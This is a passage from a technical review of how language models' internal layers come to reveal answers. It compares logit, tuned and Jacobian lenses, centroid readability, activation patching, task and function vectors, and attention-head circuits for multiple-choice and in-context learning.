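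A readout could create or misplace a jump in accuracy in three ways. The middle layers may hold the answer in directions that the unembedding doesn't read. Picking a single top answer may turn a gradual change into a sudden flip. And averaging across questions may hide how much they differ.

### Where the logit lens fails

The logit lens gives readable guesses on GPT-2, but on several other models it gives few until the late layers. Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21 of 32, even with a modified lens that runs the model's last layer before decoding. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the word the model had last read. An accuracy curve measured with the logit lens on one of these models could stay near zero and then climb steeply, regardless of what the middle layers compute.

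Belrose and colleagues give two likely causes. If the later layers add roughly the same large vector every time, the unembedding may depend on that vector, which the lens leaves out. The model may also encode the same feature in different directions at different layers, which they call representational drift. A few dimensions make this drift worse because they have very large values at some layers but not at others.

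The logit lens is therefore biased toward certain tokens regardless of the text. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average prediction at most layers differs from the model's average output by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The average outputs of Pythia-160M and the much larger Pythia-12B differ by only 0.0068 bits. Calibrated accuracy corrects for a constant preference among the answer labels, but it can't recover an answer that lies in directions that don't affect the unembedding's output.

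### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy, the tuned lens, inserts a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) before the model's own normalisation and unembedding:

$$p^{\text{tuned}}_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \cdot \text{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big).$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ translates the coordinates of layer $\ell$ into those of the last layer, and $b_\ell$ stands in for what the later layers add on average. If $A_\ell$ is the identity matrix and $b_\ell$ is zero, the formula is the logit lens, and training starts from there. The model itself stays fixed. Training adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final distribution $p_L$ and the lens's distribution, averaged over many positions in ordinary text:

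$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_L \,\|\, p^{\text{tuned}}_\ell) = \sum_{v \in V} p_L(v) \log \frac{p_L(v)}{p^{\text{tuned}}_\ell(v)}.$$

This measure is zero when the two distributions agree, and large when the lens gives a low probability to tokens that have a high probability under the model. The target is the model's own output, not the correct next word, so training doesn't reward the lens for predicting the next word more accurately than the model does. Belrose and colleagues trained each lens for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens, or about 66 million tokens in total. The trained lenses predicted the text better than the logit lens did at every layer plotted for the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, and the method also works on BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

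How far a learned lens shifts an accuracy curve depends on the model. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports that a learned lens raises decoding accuracy in the middle layers from 5–8% to 30–36%. In one example, where the model continues "best of times" with "worst", the prediction becomes visible six layers earlier with the tuned lens. The deep layers were already readable through the logit lens. The shift is much smaller in GPT-2 Small. By Balogh's figures, accuracy passes half its final value at layer 9 with the logit lens and at layer 8 with the tuned lens.

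For multiple-choice questions, the steep rise still appears when the layers are read with tuned lenses. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, applied these lenses to five models, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, on 11 datasets. They compared only the answer labels and tracked the probability of the option the model finally picks. On average, this probability rises abruptly, and at similar layers whether the final answer is right or wrong. This makes it unlikely that unread directions alone produce the jump. However, a tuned lens learns mainly from ordinary text, where lettered answers are rare, so it could miss a direction that matters only for answer letters.

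In Pythia-12B, a single middle layer seems unlikely to make an answer readable just by changing the coordinates. Belrose and colleagues found that a map trained for one layer usually works on nearby layers with only a modest loss, so the coordinates there change gradually. A coordinate change is more plausible at the last layer, where the statistics of the vectors often change sharply. Onsets very near the last layer, such as those Chelombitko and colleagues found for the names of mythological figures, are therefore more likely to come from the way the layers are read than jumps at 56% or 69% of the depth.

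### How a slow change becomes a flip

Suppose a question has two options, and the margin of the right one over the wrong one grows by the same amount $s$ at every layer:

$$m_i(\ell) = s\,(\ell - t_i).$$

Here $t_i$ is the layer at which the margin for question $i$ crosses zero. Accuracy on that question is 0 before $t_i$ and 1 after it, however small $s$ is. With $s = 0.1$ and $t_i = 18$, the margin rises from −0.5 at layer 13 to 0.5 at layer 23. The probability of the right answer rises only from 38% to 62% over those layers, but the top answer changes from wrong to right at layer 18. If every question had the same $t_i$, average accuracy would jump from 0% to 100% at that layer, even though it adds no more to the margin than any other layer.

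In practice, questions differ. If their margins at a given layer have a standard deviation of $\sigma_m$, their flips are spread over layers with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma_t = \frac{\sigma_m}{s}.$$

A steep accuracy curve therefore shows that the change per layer is large compared with the differences between questions, but not that one layer does more than its neighbours. To show that, we need a measure that changes continuously instead of one that depends only on which answer scores highest.

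Probability is such a measure, and Kim and colleagues found an abrupt rise in it. But softmax also makes a rise look steeper. With two options, if the margin rises evenly from −4 to 4, the probability rises from 2% to 98%, and most of that change happens between margins of −2 and 2. Raw margins or distances between the vectors are a stricter test of whether the rise is sharp.

### What a steep average implies about single questions

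Suppose the answer to each question changes once, from wrong to right, and the layers where this happens are normally distributed with a mean of 18. If the standard deviation is 1, the middle 68% of answers change between layers 17 and 19, and about 38% change at layer 18. If the standard deviation is 5, the middle 68% change between layers 13 and 23, and about 8% change at layer 18. A sharp rise in average accuracy therefore means that the answers change at nearly the same layer.

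The same calculation works in reverse. In the *Hard Decision Layer* measurements, 83% of Qwen3-4B's rise on QASC happened at one layer. If the flips are normally distributed, their standard deviation can be at most 0.36 layers. The limit is 0.47 layers for Llama-3.1-8B on CommonsenseQA, where one layer accounts for 71% of the rise, and 0.84 for Mistral-7B, where it accounts for 45%. These limits are rough because each dataset has only 100 questions, but all three are below one layer.

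A gradual rise in average accuracy is harder to interpret, because it can also come from individual answers flipping suddenly at different layers. The average also reflects only the net change, so a gain of 39 correct answers could mean that 39 became right, or that 50 became right and 11 became wrong.

Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by recording, for each question, the layer at which the model's top option takes its final value. These layers also cluster in peaks, and the peaks are similar for right and wrong answers. Wrong answers tend to settle a little later. Across 85 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between answering wrongly and settling late is positive in 81 but below 0.3 in 58. So difficulty spreads the questions across layers somewhat, but not enough to flatten the curve.

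The readout also affects the layer at which each question appears to settle. Belrose and colleagues expected questions that Pythia-12B took longer to learn during training to settle at later layers. With the tuned lens, the correlation was positive on all 11 tasks in their table. With the logit lens, it was negative on two of them. On one of these, a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens but −0.34 with the logit lens, which would suggest that harder questions settle at earlier layers.

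### Reading the answer from neighbouring questions

Rana looked for the answer without using the unembedding, reasoning that if a model has reached the answer "Argentina", its vector should resemble those from other questions it answers with "Argentina".

Rana took 2,256 facts from Wikidata, an open database, with 62 possible answers: 24 countries, 16 cities, 12 languages and 10 sports. Rana turned each fact into an open question, such as which country a person is a citizen of or where a film is from, and worded it in up to three ways. Four instruction-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters answered the questions, and Rana recorded the residual stream after every layer, at the last position of the prompt.

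At each layer, an answer's centroid is the average vector of the questions to which the model gave that answer, correctly or not. Rana built the centroids from questions about half of the people, towns, films and other subjects, and tested them on questions about the other half. Readability is the share of test questions whose vector is closer to the centroid of the model's final answer than to that of any other answer of the same kind. Before measuring distances, Rana kept only the 128 directions in which the vectors vary most and scaled them to equal variance, so that a few very large dimensions wouldn't dominate the distances.

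| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onset layer | 15 of 32 | 20 of 28 | 26 of 42 | 10 of 16 |
| Readability one layer earlier | 32% | 28% | 35% | 35% |
| Readability at the onset layer | 71% | 67% | 83% | 74% |
| Peak readability | 94% | 92% | 92% | 86% |
| Wrong answers corrected by a move at 90% of depth | 97% | 94% | 97% | 83% |

In Llama-3.1-8B, readability rises from 32% to 71% in one layer, and it jumps by about as much in the other three models. Two controls indicate how much of this the method could produce by itself. When Rana shuffled the answers between questions, readability was 6% to 8%. Replacing the model's vectors with a summary of the question's spelling gave 11% to 18%, since a name can hint at a country. Readability before the jump is already above both controls, but it doesn't grow as the jump approaches. It may reflect general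 associations with the subject's name.

The centroids also contain more information than the output directions for the answer words. Rana removed each vector's component along the unembedding directions of all 62 answer names, then rebuilt the centroids. At 90% of the depth, readability in Llama-3.1-8B stayed at 94%, and the whole curve hardly changed. The jump therefore can't come from the vectors simply turning towards the directions that the logit lens reads. Rana concedes that the centroid might still encode a plan to say the word, because such a plan doesn't have to lie along the output directions.

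Centroids built from plain questions worked equally well on reworded ones, at 94%. Centroids built from one type of fact also worked on other types, with a readability of 91%, so a country's centroid from questions about people largely fits questions about towns and films. At the onset, readability rose by only 7 to 19 percentage points for sports, compared with 41 to 52 for the other kinds of answer. All the sports questions were of one type and had at most ten possible answers, so Rana couldn't tell whether the kind of word or the smaller set of answers caused the smaller rise.

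Choosing the nearest centroid still means picking a winner, so readability could exaggerate a gradual change. Rana therefore also measured tightness, which is continuous and uses the original, unscaled vectors:

$$T = \frac{D_{\text{between}}}{D_{\text{within}}}.$$

$D_{\text{between}}$ is the average squared distance of the centroids from their common centre, and $D_{\text{within}}$ is the average squared distance of each question from its own answer's centroid. Tightness grows 16-fold to 25-fold from its lowest value to its highest. On a logarithmic scale, 16% to 32% of this growth occurs in the two steps into and out of the onset layer. If the growth were even, two steps would contribute 5% to 13%.

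The vectors change unusually sharply at the onset layer, but most of the gathering happens at other layers, and it continues for about ten layers after the onset. Readability rises more abruptly than the vectors gather. In Llama-3.1-8B, a single step accounts for 63% of the rise in readability from just before the jump to its peak. Much of the abruptness therefore comes from picking the nearest centroid.

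### Moving the vectors

Rana then tested whether the model uses these positions. For questions answered wrongly, Rana shifted the vector at one layer from the centroid of the given answer towards that of the right one:

$$h' = h + (c_{\text{right}} - c_{\text{given}}).$$

The model then finished its run as usual. Moves made before the onset corrected 0% to 1% of wrong answers. After the onset, the success rate rose with depth, reaching 83% to 97% nine tenths of the way through the model. Random moves of the same length produced the right answer in 2% to 4% of cases.

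The centroids lie further apart in later layers, so later moves are larger, and their size alone might explain why they correct more answers. Rana checked this by halving the first move at or after the onset, which made it about as long as the last full move before it. The halved moves corrected 4% to 16% of wrong answers, while the earlier full moves corrected 0% to 1%. In Llama-3.2-1B, Rana also enlarged the early moves. A move 17% as long as a typical vector corrected 36% of wrong answers at the onset layer and at most 2% before it. Increasing the length to 44% before the onset corrected at most 4%, the same as a random move.

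These tests are good evidence that the model starts treating the vector differently at the onset. The very high success rates near the top layers are weaker evidence, because moving the vector far in a late layer may write the answer almost directly into the output. The success rate also keeps rising after the onset, so the answer doesn't gain its full influence on the output at a single layer.

Rana suggests that early moves fail because the answer reaches the last position only at the onset, and its arrival overwrites anything added earlier, but hasn't tested this. If so, the jump marks when the information arrives at the position being read, and the model may have computed it earlier at another position. *MicroLens* gives an example of useful information at another position. When Gemma-3-4B has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Texas" is readable at the word "Dallas"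 many layers before "Austin" appears at the end of the prompt. For 40 such pairs of cities, replacing the state at the city's position gave the new state's capital 92% of the time. At the last position, where the state is also readable, the same replacement worked at most 8% of the time.

Recording only the top answer also discards information about how the other answers ranked. Rana examined near misses, where a model answers an open question wrongly but picks the right answer from a list. At the onset layer, the correct answer's centroid typically ranked first or second by distance in near misses, and fourth to eighth for other wrong answers. Both groups count as equally wrong in an accuracy score at that layer.

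### The final token from the first layer

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, found a very different curve. They studied eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and decoded each layer with what they call a representation lens. It follows the tuned-lens recipe and uses the same software:

$$p^{\text{rep}}_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \cdot \text{Norm}((I + A_\ell)h_\ell + b_\ell)\big).$$

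Writing the matrix as $I + A_\ell$ separates the correction from the original vector, so setting $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to zero gives the logit lens. They trained one map per layer on text from a 226-million-token collection of web pages, code and scientific papers, again by minimising KL divergence from the model's final output. They then counted how often the lens's top token matched the model's final top token on held-out text.

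At the first layer, the trained lens matches the final token at roughly 20% to 33% of positions, while the logit lens matches it at about 1% over the first fifth of the stack. In the middle stretch, which covers 59% of the layers on average, the trained lens rises to about 56% and the logit lens stays between 3% and 10%. The logit lens reaches 30% to 50% only in the last fifth. Someone using the logit lens would therefore place the onset in the last fifth of the model, whereas the trained lens shows a steady climb from the first layer with no onset.

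This finding doesn't contradict Rana's result, because Lombardo and colleagues count every token in running text, many of which are easy to guess, while Rana's questions require a specific fact. But the finding does show that the late, steep part of a logit-lens curve for next-word prediction can come largely from the vectors turning towards the unembedding.

It is less clear that the model has made a prediction at layer 1. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) found that early tuned-lens predictions are mostly very common tokens. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens make up over 75% of the top predictions at the first layer but about a third of the final ones. About 80% of those early predictions have changed by the last layer.

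Gupta and colleagues describe these as the model's own statistical guesses. To check that the lens wasn't producing them, they trained a lens with the most frequent token's influence on the updates cut to a thousandth of its usual level, and that token still dominated the early layers. This rules out one kind of training bias, but the guesses could still come from the lens, because minimising KL divergence rewards any lens for predicting common words when the vector contains little other information. The evidence for their lens is stronger at later layers. When they copied vectors between multiple-choice and sentiment prompts, the model's answers changed at about the layer the lens had indicated.

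### Finding an answer or computing it

A trained readout can produce an answer that the model hasn't yet computed. Suppose a middle-layer vector records only that the prompt mentions France and asks for a capital. A learned matrix could give two points each to "Paris", "French" and "euro" for the mention of France, and two points to every capital city for the request for a capital. "Paris" then gets four points, the highest score, even if the model hasn't yet looked up the capital of France. The matrix has found the answer by adding two associations it learned in training.

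A similar problem arises with probes trained directly on the right answers. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) studies a transformer that makes predictions from tables of numbers. For simple formulas such as $z = a + b \cdot c$, a linear probe finds $z$ at layer 5, while the model's own readout converges to it only around layer 8. The paper suggests that the model is somewhat inefficient on simple tasks. But the probe could also succeed if layer 5 held $a$ and the product $b \cdot c$ separately, because a linear probe can add them itself. In that case, the model might still need the next three layers to do the addition.

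Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, saw tuned lenses run ahead in this way on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compared them with a Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change to a layer's vector would alter the final vectors at the same and later positions, averaged over a thousand texts. The average is a matrix $J_\ell$ that takes the place of all the later layers:

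$$p^{\text{J}}_\ell = \text{softmax}(W_U \cdot \text{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)).$$

This procedure does not train the lens to match the model's predictions. On a question with an intermediate step, the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the depth onward, and "Mars" appeared at best among its lower-ranked tokens. In the first third of the model, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from its constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input.

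Always guessing the same token can't explain all of Lombardo and colleagues' early matches. Even the ten most common tokens together make up only about a third of Pythia-6.9B's final predictions, so a single fixed guess would match far less often than their lens did. The lens must use something about the input, and at the first layer the vector contains little beyond the current token. The lens may work mostly as a table of which word tends to follow which, such as "States" after "United". This information helps predict the next word, but the model may not have used it yet.

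Interventions can help separate the two cases. Belrose and colleagues found the directions in Pythia-410M that most affect the tuned lens, erased them one at a time from the model's vectors, and measured how the model's output changed. At layer 18, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that was important to the lens was also important to the model. So the tuned lens uses information that the model also uses, though not necessarily for the same calculation. Lombardo and colleagues ran no such tests and describe their interpretation as correlational.

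Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens matches the final output most closely at every depth, but the Jacobian lens better exposes the steps towards that output. On questions with an intermediate step, erasing that step's Jacobian-lens direction changed the output about twice as much as erasing the corresponding tuned-lens or logit-lens direction.

The Jacobian and logit lenses nearly agree on the layer where the final answer becomes readable, but the logit lens can show an intermediate step much later. Among questions that Gemma-3-4B answered correctly and whose answer was readable before any written reasoning, *MicroLens* found the answer at a median of layer 24 of 34 with the Jacobian lens, and at layer 25 or 26 with the logit lens, depending on the kind of question. For the intermediate state in the Dallas questions, the median was layer 7 with the Jacobian lens and layer 22 with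 the logit lens.

A trained lens has more difficulty producing answer letters by itself than producing the names of capital cities. Suppose there are two options, Paris and Madrid. Whether the answer is B depends on which city is right and on which is listed second. If the vector holds these two facts separately, no weighted sum of them gives the right letter in all four cases. An affine map can therefore decode the letter reliably only after the model has matched the content to its position in the list. The abrupt rise that Kim and colleagues found with tuned lenses probably reflects the layers at which the model does that matching, which makes it more informative than a similar rise for factual recall would be.

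## What does the model do before and during the rise?

Studies of prompts with demonstrations suggest that a model first identifies the task from the prompt and stores a compact representation of it at the last position. The model then applies the task to the question and writes the answer along directions that the unembedding reads. If so, accuracy stays near chance in the early layers because the model is still identifying the task, and it climbs once the model applies the task to the question.

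There is good evidence for the order of these stages. It is less certain that the last position alone holds the task. When the labels are arbitrary, the model seems to use the demonstrations again in the late layers.

### Activation patching

Much of the evidence comes from activation patching, the copying of internal vectors between runs. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, applied it to multiple-choice questions as follows:

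1. Run the model on a question whose correct option stands under B, and store the vector at the last position after every layer.
2. Run it on the same question with the correct option moved to A. After layer $\ell$, replace the last position's vector with the stored one and let the remaining layers finish.
3. Check whether the model now answers B, and repeat for every $\ell$.

If the answer changes to B, the vector at layer $\ell$ carries information that decides the letter. That information need not lie along the unembedding's directions, so patching can detect it at an earlier layer than the logit lens can. A failed patch is harder to interpret, because the vector may not hold the information yet, or later layers may overwrite it. A patch at the last layer always works, since only the unembedding follows, so the informative result is the earliest layer at which the patch succeeds.

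### Extracting a task vector

Patching can also move a whole task. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts like "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the model should answer "Yellow". They proposed that the model $T$ first compresses the demonstrations $S$ into a vector $\theta$ and then applies $\theta$ to the question $x$:

$$T([S, x]) = f(x; \theta), \qquad \theta = \mathcal{A}(S).$$

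To test this, they put a dummy question, "Plum →", after the demonstrations and stored the vector at the final arrow after some layer as $\theta$. They then gave the model only "Corn →", with no demonstrations, and replaced the arrow's vector at the same layer with $\theta$. Using a dummy question keeps the answer for "Corn" out of $\theta$, and leaving out the demonstrations prevents the later layers from attending to them.

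Across 18 simple tasks, such as translating words, finding antonyms and naming capitals, this procedure kept about 80–90% of the accuracy that the models reached with ordinary demonstrations. Without demonstrations or a task vector, accuracy was 10–20%. The seven models ranged from 2.8 to 30 billion parameters.

The procedure works best at an intermediate layer. In the three LLaMA models, scores peaked at a similar layer number even though the models differ in depth. A low score at an early layer suggests that the vector doesn't contain the task yet. At a late layer, a low score can occur even if the model hasn't lost the task, because the patch overwrites everything the last position has gathered about "Corn" and few layers remain to gather it again. By then the vector may also contain an answer for "Plum".

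Hendel and colleagues also gave the model LLaMA-style prompts demonstrating one task while inserting the vector of another. With demonstrations of "next letter" and a vector for "to uppercase", the model produced the uppercase letter 77% of the time. With past-tense demonstrations and a vector for "-ing" forms, it produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. So the inserted vector largely overrode the demonstrations, although the model could still attend to them.

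Decoding the vectors with the logit lens gives some idea of their content. For the country-to-capital task in LLaMA-13B, the top ten tokens include "capital", "cities", "Paris", "Madrid" and "London". The vector seems to contain both a description of the task and likely answers.

### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the task to particular attention heads. A layer's attention part consists of several heads, each of which gathers information from earlier positions separately. For each head, they averaged its output $\bar a$ over prompts that demonstrated a task correctly. Then they ran the model on a prompt $\tilde p$ with shuffled labels, replaced that one head's output $a$ with the average, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ increased:

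$$\text{effect} = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y].$$

The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects. In GPT-J, the sum includes 10 of the model's 448 heads. The selected heads mostly attend to the answers in the demonstrations.

Adding this vector at the last position, about a third of the way through the layers, let models perform the task with no demonstrations. Average accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J, and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. These figures count only questions that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so they measure how much of its existing ability the vector can trigger. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences, raising GPT-J's rate of producing the antonym after a phrase like *The word "x", means* from 1.5% to 55.2%.

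The vector's effect drops sharply when Todd and colleagues add it in late layers. They conclude that the vector triggers further computation in later layers, since a vector that only raised the logit of the right word should also work when added late. This fits the idea that the model represents the task before it has the answer.

The logit lens can miss this stage. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that when the task was to give a word's first letter, the function vector produced the right answer every time in an instruction-tuned Gemma-2 model, but the logit-lens score was only 0.08. A model may therefore already have identified the task while its accuracy curve is still flat in the early and middle layers.

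### How much of the task is in one vector?

Hendel and colleagues tested only simple tasks with one-token answers, and they didn't explain how the model forms or uses the vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a linear combination of the demonstrations, which would make it more like a blended example than an abstract rule. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes a stricter test for whether a model has formed a task vector. Inserting the vector must give nearly the same accuracy as the demonstrations, not just higher accuracy than the model gets without them.

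*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) argues that no single position is enough to control the task. Its interventions at one position failed, and it attributes in-context learning to output templates distributed over the prompt. This is hard to reconcile with the conflicting-task test, in which one inserted vector overrode the demonstrations. The results may be compatible if a strong enough vector at the last position can redirect the model even when it normally draws on several positions.

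### Compression, then expansion

*From Compression to Expansion* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) followed the task across all layers by measuring how the vectors at the last position cluster. Its main experiment used DeepSeek-Coder-7B and five letter tasks, such as giving the next letter or the uppercase form. Each task had 100 prompts, with 15 demonstrations per prompt. The tasks shared the same questions, so the model could tell them apart only by the demonstrations.

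At each layer, they computed the average vector $\bar h_t$ for each task $t$, and the variance $\text{var}_t$, which is the average squared distance of the task's vectors from $\bar h_t$. They then compared the variance within tasks with the distance between tasks:

$$\text{TDNV}^{(\ell)} = \sum_{t} \sum_{t' \neq t} \frac{\text{var}_t^{(\ell)} + \text{var}_{t'}^{(\ell)}}{2\,\lVert \bar h_t^{(\ell)} - \bar h_{t'}^{(\ell)} \rVert^2}.$$

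A low ratio means that prompts for the same task have similar vectors and prompts for different tasks have different ones. The ratio falls through the early layers, as the vectors cluster by task, and rises again through the later ones. Jiang and colleagues found the same U shape in Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J, and in Mamba, which is not a transformer and has no attention. In an untrained network the ratio is flat across layers, and the U develops during training.

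At about the same layer, the ratio reaches its minimum, task-vector accuracy peaks, and truncated accuracy starts to climb. Before that layer, inserting the vector into another prompt works increasingly well, but decoding it gives few right answers. After that layer, inserting it works less well and decoding it gives more right answers.

This fits with Rana's finding that vectors start to group by answer at the onset layer, because grouping by answer tends to loosen grouping by task. In the uppercase task, for example, the vectors for the questions "a" and "f" can be nearly identical while they represent only the task. Once they represent the answers "A" and "F", they have to move apart, which increases the variance within the task.

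The match between the three curves doesn't establish that compressing the task causes accuracy to rise. Part of the match may come from the test itself, because inserting a task vector at a later layer leaves fewer layers to process the question. Jiang and colleagues also offer evidence from maps that combine attention weights with their gradients. In layers 1 to 14, the important connections run between the inputs and labels of the demonstrations. In layers 15 and 16 they shift to the final token, and from layer 17 on they run mainly between the question and the final token. These maps estimate which connections matter without cutting any of them.

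### Hiding the demonstrations from later layers

Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024), in *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?*, did cut the connections. Their method, layer-from context masking, blocks attention to the demonstrations from layer $\ell$ upward. An attention head scores each earlier position before softmax turns the scores into weights. Adding $-\infty$ to the scores of the demonstrations gives them a weight of zero:

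$$\text{score}_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j + m_j, \qquad m_j = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } j \text{ is in a demonstration,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Unlike in truncation, every layer runs. If the model can still do the task, the remaining positions must already contain the information it needs from the demonstrations.

Sia and colleagues tested this on translation between English and French with five demonstrations. The prompts used the neutral markers "Q:" and "A:", so when there were no instructions, only the demonstrations revealed that the task was translation. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. The table shows the layer at which performance levels off, above which attention to the demonstrations hardly helps.

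| Model | Plateau layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | about 25 of 32 | 78% |
| BLOOM-3B | 15 to 20 of 30 | 50% to 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, into French | about 16 of 32 | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, into English | about 13 of 32 | 41% |

The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B levels off at about the same layers. On code generation, StarCoder2-3B levels off at layer 19 and StarCoder2-7B at layers 20 to 23.

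Translation scores rise steeply in the layers below the plateau. They are close to zero if the mask starts in the early layers, but moving its starting point up through a few middle layers produces jumps that account for more than 80% of the model's ceiling performance. Sia and colleagues interpret this as the model locating the task in those layers. The jump depends on the model being good at the task, though. Llama 2, which is poor at code generation, improved only gradually when they tested it on that task.

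When attention to the sentence being translated is blocked instead, performance starts to recover only if the mask begins at a much later layer, and it often levels off just a few layers before the end. So the model can stop attending to the demonstrations well before it can stop attending to that sentence, as the proposed sequence predicts.

The masking test doesn't show that the task is at the last position. The words of the question can attend to the demonstrations in the layers below the mask, so they may hold information about the task too. Sia and colleagues describe the task as encoded in the representations of the query. Their result is therefore compatible with both *Single-Position Intervention Fails* and task vectors.

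### Collecting the options, then choosing

When the prompt permits only a few answers, the model has to identify them and then pick one. Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to track these steps in four models, including Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, on four tasks with fixed answers. The tasks included MMLU (A to D) and SST, a sentiment task ("positive" or "negative"). Each prompt had four demonstrations.

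The permitted answers usually reach the top ranks in the first half of the model, but their order keeps changing in later layers. On MMLU, Pythia-6.9B favours A in the middle layers, and on the sentiment task "positive" stays ahead on average until the last layer. Whole-vocabulary accuracy can't rise until the permitted answers reach the top, whereas constrained accuracy doesn't depend on that step.

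Gupta and colleagues call the later step reasoning, but the ranks show that the order changes, not how the model decides. Their patching test gives firmer evidence that there are two steps. They copied the last position's vector from a sentiment prompt into an MMLU prompt at the same layer. When they did this in early layers, the model still answered with a letter, because the remaining layers could collect the options again. After a transition in the middle layers, the same patch made the model answer "positive" or "negative" to an MMLU question.

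The tuned lens predicted that transition well in three of the four models but not in Llama3-8B. Gupta and colleagues place the transition where the top-ranked tokens are exactly the permitted answers. In Llama3-8B, "neutral" ranked near the top on sentiment questions although it wasn't an option, and on MMLU a lowercase letter sometimes ranked in the top four. The lens therefore put the transition too late. The patching result still held because it doesn't depend on the lens.

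The test shows when the vector determines the set of possible answers. It doesn't show whether the vector also determines which of those answers the model chooses, because a vector copied from a late layer could already contain the answer to the sentiment question.

### The heads that select a letter

Wiegreffe and colleagues' patching test isolates the model's choice of answer by changing only the position of the right option. In Olmo 0724 7B Instruct, copying the vector after layer 24 from one prompt into the other switches the answer to the first prompt's letter. (The model has 32 layers, and their discussion numbers the last one 31.) Layer 24 has this effect both on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, and on a simple task where the prompt gives the answer and the model only has to find its letter. Patching the outputs of individual attention heads traced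 the effect at layer 24 to a single head.

The letter becomes readable with the logit lens slightly later, and the predicted letter's score increases most at layers 26 and 29. The MLPs raise the scores of all the letters about equally, while attention heads at layers 26, 27 and 29 separate the chosen letter from the rest. Only one to four of the 32 heads in a layer contribute noticeably. In this model, the information that decides the answer is in place at least two layers before the main rise in the letter's logit lens score.

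Unusual option labels make the steps easier to see. When the options are labeled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo first gives some probability to A, B, C and D, which aren't in the prompt, then switches abruptly to the right labels at layer 29. Qwen 2.5 1.5B does the same, switching at layer 23. This suggests that part of what looks like collecting options is a tendency to predict the usual letters.

Another patch suggests the same division of roles between layers. When the researchers keep the correct option in its place but change the labels from letters to numerals, layer 29 matters instead of layer 24. They suggest one possible explanation, that layer 24 encodes the option's position in the list and layer 29 encodes the label for that position.

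Several other studies also distinguish choosing an option from producing its label. Wiegreffe and colleagues recount that Lieberum and colleagues found "correct letter heads" in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, which attend from the last position to the right label. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) describes "decision heads" that attend to the contents of the options, especially the line break after each one, and move information about which option is there to the last position. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) mentions earlier evidence of heads that focus on the line break after the correct item. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) treats deciding on an option and binding it to a symbol as two stages, and cites evidence that the middle layers move information about the option's place in the list to the last position.

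Rana suggests that accuracy jumps when the answer reaches the last token position. On multiple-choice questions, for example, a few attention heads may move the answer there from the line break after the chosen option within a layer or two.

### Looking up arbitrary labels

A task vector is a natural explanation when the model already knows the task, such as translation, but it works less well when the labels are arbitrary. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied Qwen3-4B-Base, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B using prompts with up to twelve demonstrations. The prompts label unpleasant sentences "bar" and pleasant ones "foo", a rule the model can't have learned in training.

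An attention head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier position. It then copies a mixture of value vectors, weighted by how well the keys match. In Gao and Gao's account, the model uses this to build a lookup table inside the prompt. For Qwen3-4B-Base, counting layers from 1, it works as follows:

1. About 20 heads in layers 11 to 24 carry the class of each demonstrated sentence, such as pleasant or unpleasant, to the label that follows it.
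2. At the last position, heads in layers 22 to 30 compare the class of the new sentence with the stored classes and copy the matching labels.
3. Heads in layers 31 to 36 help turn what has been copied into logits.

Two patching tests distinguish the roles of keys and values. When Gao and Gao swapped the two labels throughout the prompt, the values at the label tokens in layers 22 to 30 carried 86% of the effect on the answer. When they kept the labels and replaced one sentence with one of the other class, the keys in those layers carried 82%. Replacing the sentence with another of the same class hardly changed the answer, so the keys reflect the sentence's class rather than its wording.

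One experiment tested how complete the account is by keeping 189 of the model's 1,152 heads, along with the late MLPs, and replacing the outputs of the remaining heads at the last position. The model then preferred the right label at least as strongly as before. Random sets of the same size did much worse. But this tests only the lookup, because the earlier positions ran normally and still built the table.

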